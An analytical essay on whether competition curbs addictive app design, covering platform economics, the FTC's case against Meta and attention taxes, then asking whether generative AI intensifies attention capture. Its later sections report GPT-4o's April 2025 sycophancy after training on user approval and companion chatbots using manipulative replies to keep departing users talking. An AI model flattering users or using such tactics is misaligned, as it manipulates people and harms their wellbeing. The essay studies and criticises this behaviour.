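In theory, competition protects users because the risk of losing them restrains a company even while they stay. Users of a free app pay no money, but they have to look at ads, so economists treat the *ad load*, the share of posts that are ads, as a kind of price. Suppose one in five posts is an ad on one app and one in ten on a rival. If ads take as long to view as other posts, an hour on the first app includes twelve minutes of ads and an hour on the second includes six. Competition should push ad loads down, just as it pushes down ordinary prices.

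The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) contains some evidence that competition protects users. It is the ruling in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) antitrust case against Meta. Meta shows fewer ads among Reels, its short videos, than in its other features. The FTC itself argued that Meta does so because it faces competition in short videos.

But the main thing a user gives up for an hour on an app is the hour itself, and ads add only a little to that. When Facebook showed a small group of users no ads, they spent only 7% more time on it. Even that small increase weakens the argument that competition protects users. Fewer ads make each hour more pleasant, so people spend more hours, and the woman could lose a little more sleep if apps compete this way.

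### Two apps and one evening

The opposing case is that competition erodes any restraint companies have. Suppose people spend two hours a day watching video, divided between two apps, A and B. Each company chooses either a restrained design, which stops after every clip, or a compulsive one, with autoplay and frequent notifications. Apps with the same design get 60 minutes each, but a compulsive app gets 80 minutes when its rival is restrained. The compulsive design costs as much to run as five minutes of viewing earns in advertising. The table gives each company's profit, measured in minutes of advertising revenue, and an invented score for how well the outcome suits each app's main users.

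| A's design | B's design | A's profit | B's profit | Value to A's users | Value to B's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Compulsive | Restrained | 75 | 40 | 7 | 8 |
| Restrained | Compulsive | 40 | 75 | 8 | 7 |
| Compulsive | Compulsive | 55 | 55 | 5 | 5 |

If B is restrained, A earns 75 instead of 60 by becoming compulsive. If B is compulsive, A earns 55 instead of 40. A's managers therefore choose the compulsive design whatever B does, and B's managers reason the same way. Both companies end up with 55 when they could have had 60, and their users are worse off. A manager who held back alone would lose a third of her app's viewing time.

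The table assumes that nobody quits. Suppose some of A's users leave for good when it becomes compulsive, while B stays restrained. A then gains from the change only if it keeps more than about 81% of its users, because 81% of 80 minutes, minus five for running costs, is roughly the 60 it had before. If a fifth of users would leave, A would lose by changing, and competition would protect users. The "Digital Addiction" experiment gives some reason to doubt that so many would leave, since participants foresaw their habits but did little about them in advance.

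### When rivals make platforms more addictive

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, include the decision to stay away in their model. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join and divides her attention among them. With K platforms, her payoff is

u(a₁, d₁) + … + u(a_K, d_K) − C(a₁ + … + a_K)

where a₁ is the attention she gives the first platform, d₁ is its addictiveness, and C is the cost of the attention, including what else she could have done with it. Her total attention cannot exceed a limit A. Each platform earns revenue in proportion to the attention it gets.

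Addictiveness lowers the user's utility u at every level of use but raises the benefit of using the platform a little longer. She would therefore rather not join an addictive platform, but if she does join, she spends more time on it. One formula with these properties is u = 1 − e^(−(a − d)), where a is the attention she gives the platform and d is its addictiveness. If a is measured in hours and d is 0.3, she has to spend 18 minutes on the platform to be as well off as she would be on a platform without addictive features before spending any time there.

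Ichihashi and Kim use this formula in an example where C is half of total attention. Solving the example for four limits gives:

| Time available | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | User's payoff with one | User's payoff with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 48 minutes | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60 minutes | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |
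| 120 minutes | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

A user would choose to spend about 42 minutes on a single platform with no addictive features. If she has only 30 minutes, the platform gets all of them anyway and has no reason to make itself worse by becoming addictive. With two platforms, each can take minutes from the other by becoming more addictive, and both do so until she would be just as happy using only one.

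If a user has one hour available, a single platform can stretch her use from 42 minutes to 60, and it becomes so addictive that she is barely willing to join. A second platform protects her in this case, because she could drop either one and use the other. If she has two hours, she has enough time for both, so they hardly compete and each behaves like a monopolist.

Competition therefore does most harm when attention is scarce. Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the time available. Ichihashi and Kim prove, under a technical condition, that with enough platforms users would be better off if the companies maximized their joint profit. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, the same holds however much attention people have. The companies would then also earn more by agreeing to limit addictiveness, as the two apps in the payoff table would.

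These results depend on how people use platforms. If the user could join only one, platforms would compete for that decision and addictiveness would fall to zero. If a feature made an app both better and more absorbing, competition would improve the service. The results also assume that the user knows how addictive each platform is before she joins, which favors the view that competition protects users.

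Ichihashi and Kim also assume that when a monopolist would earn the same at several levels of addictiveness, it chooses the one that is best for the user. This favours the conclusion that competition harms users, because if the monopolist chose the worst level, competition would never harm them. The assumption is unnecessary when addictive features cost something to build, because the monopolist then has its own reason to avoid features that don't raise its earnings.

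The model also suggests that personal time limits may not change how companies design their apps, because no company redesigns its product for a single user. A limit on everyone's total use can make apps less addictive, since platforms have less to gain from trying to increase that total, although they still compete for the time the limit allows.

### Selling access to the user

Platforms also compete to sell ads. *Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2022) studies what happens when fewer companies sell them. It treats platforms as brokers that use their knowledge of what each user might buy to sell targeted ads to producers who want to reach her.

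Suppose an established shoe company earns $10 from a woman if she never hears of a new competitor and $3 if she does, while the newcomer would earn $4 from her. One ad would tell her about the newcomer. She uses two separately owned platforms, each with one ad slot. The established company would have to outbid the newcomer on both, paying at least $8 to protect $7, so it doesn't try. If the platforms merge, their owner can sell both slots to the established company for $6, which is more than the newcomer would pay, and the woman never hears about the newcomer.

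The effect of a merger between two platforms depends on how many people use both. If everyone does, the merger leaves each user with one seller of her attention instead of two. If nobody does, each user already had only one seller, and the merger changes nothing. Total hours on the platforms could be the same in both cases, so Prat and Valletti warn against judging mergers by total use.

Parker and Bruni, in a comment also titled *Attention Oligopoly*, object that Prat and Valletti's model doesn't necessarily capture how platforms operate. Prat and Valletti's online appendix relaxes several of the simplest assumptions, including the single ad slot. But their model covers harm to users only as shoppers and leaves out how compulsive the platforms are. A merger could therefore make a user's shoes more expensive while, in Ichihashi and Kim's model, making her apps less addictive.

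### Users who wish a platform did not exist

Being able to leave a platform protects users less if leaving alone would make them worse off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had real incentives to answer truthfully. The usual valuation is the payment someone would need to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. The researchers also estimated what the platform would be worth to students if the others left too.

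Suppose a student would need to be paid $50 to leave TikTok for a month on her own. The app itself might make her life $20 worse, but missing what her friends are talking about would make it $70 worse. If everybody left, she would miss nothing, so she would pay up to $20 for that to happen. The usual method would record the $50 as a benefit of the app, although she would rather the app did not exist.

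These amounts are invented, but the experiments found the same pattern. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students. When Bursztyn and colleagues also counted the effects on non-users, they found a loss. Students would pay for everyone to leave a platform that they would not leave on their own. The researchers call this a product market trap. An earlier version of the paper gives luxury brands as another example, since people without them may have lower social status.

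In such a market, a better rival can't easily win users one at a time, because each would have to leave her friends behind. But students on a campus probably share more of their social life online than most adults do, and they may have been too hopeful about life without TikTok, since people who lose one feed often turn to another.

### How a court measured competition

The FTC's case against Meta produced unusually good evidence of that switching. The agency said that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends, and that Facebook and Instagram's only competitors in this market were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

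Judges often decide what belongs in a market by asking whether one company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market has to include that too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Judge James Boasberg asked whether their owner could profitably make them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, for example by adding ads. Nobody had measured this directly, so he relied on where people's time goes when an app becomes costly or unavailable. *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms* takes a similar approach, recommending that antitrust focus on competition for attention instead of on particular products.

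The evidence he considered best came from John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked app use on the phones of 6,000 people, then paid a random group of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over four weeks. They cut their use by about two-thirds. For each app, List divided its share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. If YouTube had 10% of someone's phone time and then got 21% of the freed time, its ratio would be 2.1. A ratio well above one suggests that people treat the app as a substitute.

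| | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Bans and outages gave similar results. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, depending on the measurement. In the nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Instagram there rose by 150%, compared with about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries.

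In November 2025 Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Meta's apps and that Meta has no monopoly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals (4)*, he put Meta's share of the total time spent on these apps below 50%.

The evidence that these companies compete for the same hours is persuasive. Meta's experts and executives supplied most of it, but the FTC offered no switching data of its own. However, switching is compatible with both accounts of competition. In the payoff table, minutes also move from one app to the other, yet users end up worse off.

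Judge Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia also found that Meta's apps had improved. Meta developed Reels in response to TikTok and spent about $4 billion on them in 2024. Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without them, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook showed some users 20% more of these posts, the time they spent hardly changed. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

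This treats time as a measure of value, although the videos may only be harder to stop watching, a quality Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreish". The lower rate of quitting is better evidence of value, because people who felt worse off would probably have quit more often. List's experiment suggests that users place little value on the time, since participants gave up two-thirds of their time on an app for $4 an hour. But many of them moved to another feed, so the payment mainly shows that they only slightly preferred the first app to the next.

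### Advertising and subscriptions

A flat monthly fee removes the direct reward for keeping people on an app longer. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed price add no addictive features because they can charge more for a better service, but their users aren't always better off.

Suppose a user divides one hour between two platforms and has no other use for it, with the same utility formula as before. If the platforms sell advertising, they choose an addictiveness of 0.17 and her payoff is 0.56. If they charge a price instead, addictiveness is zero and the two services are worth 0.79 to her, but she pays 0.31 for them, so her payoff is 0.48, lower than with advertising.

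The model assumes the price is unrelated to how much people use the service. But heavy users may renew more often, which could be why Netflix's chief executive counted sleep as a competitor even though the company made its money from subscriptions.

European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions of its apps, which cost €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 on a phone. Fewer than 0.01% of users have paid for them. Boasberg reasonably took this as a sign that people hardly mind Meta's ads, but it is weak evidence about demand for a less compulsive product, because the subscription removes the ads and leaves the ranked feed in place.

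### A tax on attention capture

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose a tax to change what companies earn from extra minutes. They regard attention as a commons, like a pasture that many farmers can graze and none has reason to spare. Platforms collect attention and sell it to advertisers, and neither party pays for the damage to health, personal autonomy or politics. A Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, would charge the platforms for it:

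T = SMC(Q*) − PMC(Q*)

Q* is the amount of attention capture that is best for society. SMC is what capturing one more unit costs society as a whole, and PMC is the part of that cost the platform bears. If another hour costs society 25 cents and the platform bears 10 of them, the tax is 15 cents an hour.

Nobody knows the figure that corresponds to the 25 cents. To find it, a government would have to put a price on poorer concentration, lower mood and political hostility, then subtract benefits such as access to information. Researchers still disagree about whether some of these harms exist. Belgroun and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but point out that many countries tax carbon without knowing exactly how much damage it does. They also argue that governments should act on serious risks before the science is settled.

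Part of the burden falls on the user, and the standard economic view assumes she has already taken it into account. That part can justify a tax only if her use exceeds what she endorses. Pigou's reasoning better fits the effects on non-users that Bursztyn and colleagues studied, because non-users had no say in them.

Belgroun and colleagues also describe a proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez that avoids pricing the harm. A platform would pay nothing for a user whose time on it stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, it would pay an amount that rises with her time and depends on the revenue from the extra time. Belgroun and colleagues suggest a similar charge for notifications.

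The form of such a tax may matter as much as the rate. In the payoff table, a flat tax on advertising revenue reduces the profits from both designs, and the compulsive one remains more profitable until the rate passes 75%. If the government instead took all revenue from viewing above 60 minutes, an app with a restrained rival would gain nothing by becoming compulsive. But if both apps were already compulsive, the first to change would lose money, because its viewing time would fall from 60 minutes to 40. The threshold must be below 45 minutes for restraint to be more profitable whatever the rival does.

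A tax on minutes would also penalize an app that people use for longer because it is good. Belgroun and colleagues mention that an hour of a serious course on YouTube may be worth more than an hour of short videos, but the tax would treat them the same.

### When each case holds

Competition protects people best when they choose between products before a habit forms and know how their choice will affect their free time. It also protects them from drawbacks they notice at once, such as a crowded screen or too many ads. But it weakens companies' restraint when people use several products side by side, companies earn money for each minute of use, and people's total available time is nearly fixed.

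Short-video apps meet the first two of these conditions for erosion. The third is less certain, because the time Americans spend on games and leisure computer use rose by about half between 2015 and 2025. If the apps can still take time from television or sleep, even a monopolist would have reason to make its app compulsive, and breaking up a dominant company could help. More rivals could make matters worse, however, if the apps mostly take time from each other.

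When people stay on a platform because their friends are there, the number of companies may matter less than whether friends can leave together. The modest form of premise (4), that competition does not reliably correct the problem, is therefore plausible for these apps. It does not follow that users would be safer with a monopoly.

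## Whether generative AI makes attention capture more effective

Premise (5) is that more capable AI strengthens the effect. Most of the evidence so far concerns recommenders, which choose among existing videos and posts. A generative system can create the item, adapt it during a conversation and act as a companion. It could generate a film about allotments for the woman with the phone, or ask her how the call to her brother went.

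### From choosing items to making them

A recommender looks for the item with the highest score in a catalogue C. A generative system can search a larger set G, which contains everything in C and everything the system could make. Therefore

best score in G ≥ best score in C

The inequality does not determine the size of the gain, and making more items of the same kind may add little. Suppose the clips' appeal to the woman follows a normal distribution, and the system always finds the best one. The best of a thousand clips is then on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion 6.1. Each thousandfold increase in supply adds less than the one before. Generative AI would add more if her tastes were so unusual that hardly anyone made clips for them.

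Conversation is a bigger change than a larger supply of clips, because each reply can depend on what the user has just said, so no catalogue could contain it in advance. If generative AI greatly increases attention capture, chatbots are therefore the more likely cause.

### How approval can teach a chatbot to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. After learning from example answers, a model goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

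Suppose the woman has written an angry message to her brother and asks a chatbot whether to send it. The chatbot could frankly advise her to wait until morning, or flatter her by praising her honesty. A signal for quality gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, but their chances of a thumbs-up are 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. If quality has weight one and approval has weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5. Raising *w* from zero to 0.3 would leave the frank reply ahead, but a second increase of the same size would put the flattering one first.

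Something similar apparently happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

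OpenAI's tests of the new version of GPT-4o before release were mostly favourable. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, copy on OpenAI's forum).

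The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can teach a model to flatter and that ordinary tests can miss the flattery. It is weaker evidence about the time people spend, because OpenAI did not report that users stayed longer with the flattering version or that it rewarded the model for long conversations. But OpenAI's tests on users also track usage patterns, and a company that releases whichever version people use more is selecting for retention, even if it never trains a model on it. This selection is slow because a company compares far fewer versions than reinforcement learning compares replies.

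Chat logs suggest what a model might learn if developers did reward long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who hope for romance may both bring up the subject and stay longer.

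### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps let users chat with a bot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

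The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then choose a goodbye message. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

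| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the plain one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages, but enjoyment explained none of the increases. In a coded sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go. The extra time is a clear case of attention capture, because the participants had already said they were leaving.

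However, manipulative replies to goodbyes would add little time to the average conversation. In logs from real users, De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users say goodbye in 23.2% of conversations, 37.4% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, and each manipulative reply adds 82 seconds (the largest effect in the experiment), the average conversation becomes about seven seconds longer. The effect would be larger for heavy users, because people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

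These tactics may also drive customers away. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics increased people's intention to quit the app and to criticize it to others, and coercive or needy language had the largest effect. A company that tuned its goodbye messages carefully would therefore probably drop those in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and keep those that promise "one more thing".

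The audit can't establish whether anyone tuned these apps to hold users. Three of the six apps carried ads, and those three included both the app with the highest rate of manipulation and the one with the lowest rate above zero. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a clingy character's lines may come from romantic fiction in the training data.

### Hooks in general-purpose chatbots

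*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models for nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour. One is the "engagement hook", any tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. The others include flattery, claims to have human experiences and offers to replace human relationships. The test has 969 opening messages, some from real ChatGPT users and the rest rewritten from real messages, and 3,147 checks of the models' replies.

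xAI's Grok models went from failing 67.3% of the checks to 13.8% in 19 months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of capability, failed 28.6% and 19.2%. Giving a model more time to reason made no difference. These rates combine the nine behaviours, so they don't measure how often a model uses hooks. They also overstate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages on which older models had failed.

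The results still count against a simple version of premise (5), in which more capable models automatically get better at holding people's attention. Grok's improvement suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour while capability rises. Developers might have trained newer models on the test messages, which became public in May 2026, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private.

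### Trials of chatbot use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of chatbot use and loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 adults in the trial agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more responsive and expressive, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

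Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The gap between text and voice may be partly because listening takes longer than reading. Comparing the two voices is closer to a test of engaging design, and participants spent 36 seconds a day, or 11%, longer with the engaging one. But Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, note that participants received $100 for completing the study, so many probably stopped after the required five minutes. Companion apps may also hold people for longer. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that users spend about four times as long with them as with ChatGPT.

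Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Time of use was not randomly assigned, so loneliness may have caused the longer use. The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. With time of use held constant, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people given a free choice. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the season.

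*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who chatted with Replika every day for three weeks with others who played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The participants had not sought out a companion, though, and people who do may respond differently.

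Studies of people who already use AI companions disagree. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

The best evidence about everyday use comes from an experiment in which people temporarily gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and those who complied received $40 a week. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

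The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more social support and more in-person contact. The estimated gain in time spent socializing was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. Emotional state and working time did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

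Open answers suggest two ways this could have happened. Some participants had more free time or fewer distractions, because using ChatGPT had taken time from other activities. Others asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. For them, the chatbot had removed a reason to talk to someone, which it could do in a thirty-second exchange. A system that answers questions well would have this effect even if its developer did not optimize it for engagement.

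The result needs replication. The effect on loneliness was small and only moderately significant (p = 0.028), and participants knew which group they were in. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the other group dropped out before the final survey, although the result held when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out the people most attached to AI.

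### Generated-video feeds

In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of short videos made entirely with AI. OpenAI's Sora app looked like TikTok, and users could scan their faces and put themselves into the videos. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*, downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February. Downloads don't show how many people kept using the app, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Sora reached about a million users, soon dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered.

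OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. In *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, Constantin (2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and scrolled for three hours one Saturday. The Information later reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that the company might bring Sora back.

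Meta's Vibes has lasted longer, but the evidence that it keeps users comes from Meta. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* reports that Meta claimed "strong early traction" and began testing a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta also said that the number of people generating media in its AI app each day had tripled in a year. Social Media Today points out that this comparison is misleading because Vibes did not exist a year earlier. Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, notes that Meta gave no usage figures for Vibes.

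So far, an endless supply of generated video has not been enough to hold an audience. But on these feeds, users made the clips and the app distributed them, much as on TikTok. Neither company has shown what would happen if a system made each clip for one viewer and adapted the next to her reaction.

### Reasons to expect a smaller change

Even a much better generated feed could only grow by taking time from something else. It could grow for years by replacing television, but after that it would have to cut into sleep, work or time with other people, which is harder because of habits and obligations.

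Personalization may also have diminishing returns. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta's largest update so far to the ranking of Reels raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) reports larger increases for the last quarter of 2025, when ranking improvements raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% and time spent on Threads, a newer app, by 20%. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. They are consistent with large gains on a young app and small ones where engineers have worked for years, though many small gains can add up.

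People may also care who made something. The woman watches her brother's clip because it shows his allotment, and a better-looking generated clip would not replace it. Even Sora's main feature depended on real faces, and Meta said that people send many Vibes clips to friends as direct messages. This gives human work some protection against AI content, probably more for clips of friends than for background music or jokes from strangers.

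The remaining obstacle is cost. A recommender can send one video to a million people, but a reply written for one person is usually no use to anyone else. Sora cost a million dollars a day for 500,000 users, which is about $2 per user per day, or $730 a year. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each user of its established apps, presumably in its richest markets. Sora would have lost money even if it had earned that much per user. But text costs far less to generate than video, and prices fall. Meta expects to make Muse, its new AI agent, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. A tenfold fall would have brought Sora's cost down to about 20 cents per user per day.

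### How chatbots earn money

Suppose an hour of conversation costs a company 20 cents. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, the company keeps $18 when she talks for ten hours and $8 when she talks for sixty. As long as she renews, the company has a reason to keep her answers short. A free user is worse for the company, which loses 20 cents for every hour she talks.

Advertising reverses this. If ads earn 50 cents an hour, each extra hour nets 30 cents, so the company profits from keeping free users longer. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai already carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues studied them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. That may be true, but ads give the company a financial reason to start, which it lacked when subscriptions paid for everything.

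A commission on sales creates a different incentive from advertising. According to Cadena 3, Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of what they buy through it. More than a quarter of the active users who shop this way spend over $200 per purchase on average. At a hypothetical 2% commission, a $200 purchase would earn Meta $4, as much as eight hours of advertising at 50 cents an hour. Meta would therefore gain more by influencing one such purchase than by holding the user's attention for an evening.

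### More hours or more influence per hour

The effect of a system on someone's life is roughly

total effect = hours × effect per hour

Critics of feeds usually worry about how many hours people spend on them. Chatbots may do more to change how much that time affects people's decisions. Ten minutes talking to a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother can decide whether a woman calls him, while ten minutes of watching clips may only delay her bedtime. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people who had held an account for longer did, perhaps because they had built AI further into their routines.

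Deeper influence can be good, as when an AI's frank reply stops someone from sending an angry message. How far AI can change what people believe is a separate question. Screen time could fall even as AI played a larger part in people's decisions, and a regulator who measured only screen time would record this as an improvement.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause against unpredictable rewards, the part aimed most directly at engagement.

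China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, barred services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and ruled out dependence as a design goal. The ban on obstruction addresses how services respond when users say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues studied. The reminders would rarely appear for people like those in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

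### A trial that could decide the question

To test premise (5), researchers would have to separate what a system can do from what its developers optimize it for. They could randomly assign people to four versions of one app. Two would choose among existing items, and two would make items and adapt them to the user. In each pair, developers would optimize one version for time spent and the other for use that people endorse a day later. The results, in invented minutes a day, might be:

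| | Optimized for time | Optimized for endorsed use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses existing items | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Makes and adapts items | 95 | 60 | 35 |

In this example, generative AI increases time in both columns, but the ten extra minutes in the second may only mean that the app has become better. Premise (5) depends on the increase in the difference between the columns, from 20 minutes to 35. If that increase were close to zero, generative AI would not make attention capture worse, however long people used it.

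The trial should run for months, since habits and resentment take time to build. It should use sleep-tracking watches and time diaries to record what the time spent on the system replaces. It should also record whether people still approve of the decisions they made with the system's help. If daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, detecting a five-minute change in the difference would take about 4,500 people in each of the four groups. Pinterest used a far larger sample to test a single ranking change.

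## Persuasion and trust

How much a chatbot can influence people's decisions depends partly on how much they trust what it tells them. People who worry about AI often describe trust as another finite resource that these systems use up.

Trusting someone means relying on them without checking, which saves attention. If a woman's brother texts that his train arrives at six and she drives to the station without looking at the timetable, she trusts him. He is trustworthy if the times he gives are usually right. People can trust someone who isn't trustworthy, as victims of fraud do, or waste time checking someone who is.

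### Whether trust is finite

Unlike the hours in a day, trust has no fixed total. If a woman's brother gives her correct train times for a year, she can trust him more without trusting anyone else less. Trust is therefore not finite in the sense of premise (1).

Trust can be scarce because it builds slowly and can disappear quickly. Suppose a customer thinks a new supplier is equally likely to be careful, and never send a wrong invoice, or careless, and get one in ten wrong. After ten correct invoices, she should be 74% confident that the supplier is careful. She needs 44 correct invoices to reach 99%, and a single wrong one reduces her confidence to zero.

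Trust is valuable because it saves attention. Someone who gets 40 messages a day and needs three minutes to check each one would spend two hours a day checking them all. If her time is worth $20 an hour, each check costs her $1. If believing a fraudulent message costs her $50 on average, checking is worthwhile only when more than one message in fifty is fraudulent.

| Share of fraudulent messages | Daily cost of trusting every message | Daily cost of checking every message |
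|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $40 |
| 3% | $60 | $40 |

When 1% of the messages are fraudulent, she trusts them all and loses $20 a day. If software lets fraudsters send more and the share rises to 3%, she does better to check every message. Her daily loss then doubles to $40, and she spends nearly all of the two hours on honest messages. The fraudsters bear none of this loss, so they can overuse trust as farmers can overuse a shared pasture. In practice she would trust her brother and check strangers, which would reduce her loss, but honest strangers would still find her harder to reach.

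### What makes a chatbot persuasive

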